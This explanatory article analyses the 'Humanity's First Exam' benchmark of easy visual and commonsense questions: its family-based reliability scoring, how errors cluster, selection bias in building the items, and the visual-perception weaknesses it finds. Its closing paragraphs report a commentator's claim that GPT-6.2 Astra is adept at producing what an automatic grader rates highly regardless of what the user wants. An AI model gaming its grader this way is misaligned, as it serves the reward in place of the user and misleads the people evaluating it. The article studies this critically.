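Kelly and colleagues at Google released Humanity's First Exam (HFE) on 24 November 2026. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. HFE measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

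The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. To write the seeds, Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by AI systems, sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, and wrote new questions for each kind. A seed had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve with common sense or perception. It also needed what they call shock value, meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

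The main score, "family pass⁴", gives a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers all four correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A looser measure, "family pass@4", gives credit for solving a family at least once in repeated tries.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

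#### What the gap between 97% and 86% means

Even a very good model will score lower on 16 answers than on one, by an amount that depends on how its errors are distributed. The table gives the family score for a model with 97% accuracy on single tries under three assumptions about that distribution.

| How the errors fall | Calculation | Families fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has its own 3% chance of being wrong | 0.97¹⁶ | 61% |
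| The model always misses 3% of the prompts, scattered at random, and never misses the others | 0.97⁴ | 89% |
| The model always misses 3% of the families, and never misses the others | 0.97 | 97% |

The real average of 85.8% is far above 61%, so the best models' errors are concentrated on a minority of questions rather than occurring randomly at the same low rate on all of them. If its errors were spread evenly, a model would need to be right 99% of the time to reach 85.8%.

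Two patterns fit the scores about equally well. The models may get a few prompts wrong every time, as in the middle row. Or they may always be right on about 86% of families and right about 79% of the time on the rest. The second pattern also gives 97% on single tries, since 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.79 ≈ 0.97, and the models would have about a 2% chance (0.79¹⁶) of getting all 16 attempts right on any one of the remaining families.

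A common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask a model several times and take the majority answer. If the model is right 80% of the time on a question, the majority of five tries is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, voting makes things worse, and the majority is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right, but not on those it consistently gets wrong.

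The top five models solved every family of easy questions in HFE at least once, which supports the view that the ability is present but unreliable. But solving a family once is a low bar, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions with a simple, well-defined answer, and repeated tries give a model several chances to reach it.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. If a model is 97% accurate per step and its errors are independent, it would fail more than half of tasks with at least 23 steps. If its errors cluster around certain weak points, it would complete many long tasks but fail repeatedly on those that contain one of them.

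#### Were the questions fair to the models?

Earlier tests built from model failures may exaggerate how often models fail, and HFE partly shares this problem. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were two of Google's Gemini 3.1 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all from the first half of 2026.

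This filter is milder than adversarial filtering. Five models answered each question four times, so a question had 20 chances to produce an error. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of questions would pass the filter through random errors alone (1 − 0.95²⁰). The models that now lead the ranking were also not on the panel, so the questions were not selected for making those models fail. Still, the filter removed every question that the older models answered correctly on all 20 tries, so 97% probably understates how often current models get ordinary easy questions right.

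The selection also favoured people, because a seed stayed only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%. People evidently make mistakes on easy questions too, most likely when they count objects or read a sign in a hurry.

A fair comparison of reliability would need people's scores on whole families. If people's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 21% of families (0.908¹⁶). The real figure should be higher, because people's errors presumably cluster too, and someone who miscounts the mugs can look again. The raters' single attempts don't show whether a careful person would do better or worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

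With only 136 families, small differences between models are not reliable. A model tends to pass or fail the four prompts in a family together, so Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. A rough calculation gives a margin of about 4 or 5 points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra and 7 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's lead over Fable is therefore real, but Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Fable may be due to chance.

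The order was reversed on SimpleBench in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Those were earlier versions of the models, and three points is within the noise, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that the two tests measure different things. SimpleBench contains only text, while more than half of HFE's prompts include a picture.

### How much of the problem is sight?

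HFE has 316 prompts that combine text with an image and 228 that use text alone. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

The 316 prompts with images made up 58% of the test but accounted for at least 73% of the errors, so a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to produce an error as one without. If the same split holds for a model with 97% accuracy overall, it answers about 98% of the text-only prompts correctly and 96% of those with images.

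Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time improved answers about images far less than answers to text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that a reasoning model works through its steps in words. If it has misread the picture, more steps only build on the misreading, whereas it can reread a written question exactly.

These results support the view that the remaining problems are mostly visual. They are weaker evidence about common sense, because HFE tests very little of it. Kelly and colleagues label only 16 prompts, or four families, "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning", which covers basic physics, gravity and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of view). Another eight prompts concern cause and effect. Failing one of the four families lowers a model's score in that category by 25 points, so a score on common sense alone would not mean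 much. Most of the other categories test counting, reading, arithmetic or following instructions exactly.

The coffee mugs illustrate the difference. To count the mugs without steam, a model has to see steam and count. To judge which drinks had probably gone cold, it would also have to know that hot drinks steam, and treat its conclusion as open to revision because someone may have ordered an iced coffee. A model's answer to the counting question therefore doesn't show whether it can do this further reasoning.

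#### Furniture and photographs

Some visual skills involving everyday objects are improving quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports on a test, tracked by Epoch AI, in which a model identifies assembly mistakes in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best model was right 28% of the time in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra was right about 80% of the time by September 2026.

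The task is difficult because the model has to infer a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture, compare it with the correct design, and find the discrepancy, such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. Progress on it shows that models' trouble with spatial position in images is not a fixed limit. If captions rarely describe where things are, as some argue, then either developers have found better training data or models can learn spatial relations from other sources.

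Finding a mistake by comparing an object with a known design is only a small part of physical common sense. Someone who sees that a shelf is missing a bracket also expects it to tip under the weight of books and avoids standing beneath it. This requires predicting what will happen next, which a photograph does not show. Epoch AI also found GPT-6 Astra too slow to guide someone during assembly. HFE consists of single questions with single answers, and SimpleBench is entirely in text, so neither tests whether a system could act sensibly in a real kitchen or workshop.

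### Does it hold for text, then?

Results on SimpleBench and the text-only part of HFE suggest that the best current models largely have common sense when working with text. They score in the human range on SimpleBench and probably answer about 98% of the text-only HFE questions correctly. Both tests, however, make clear what the model has to find out. On the impossible requests in SaliTrap, which are also in text, the best model avoided the trap in only 55% of items, although Wu and colleagues had chosen the items because they defeated models of that generation. The difference is probably due partly to that selection and partly to whether the question directs attention to the fact that matters.

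Everyday requests are often closer to SaliTrap in this respect, because people seldom say exactly what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. Users' reactions to the model were mostly negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

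GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on HFE. If Mowshowitz is right, the most reliable model on easy, clearly stated questions can be poor at inferring what people leave unstated in their requests. The evidence for this is one experienced commentator's judgement and a collection of users' reactions rather than a measurement, and people annoyed with a new product are more likely to post about it.

The complaints have a second possible explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Astra is very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches the user's intention. Such a model may understand what the user wants but pursue something else, in which case the problem is what its training rewarded, not its common sense. Asking the model separately what the user probably wants would help distinguish this from a failure of common sense, just as separate questions about facts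 do.
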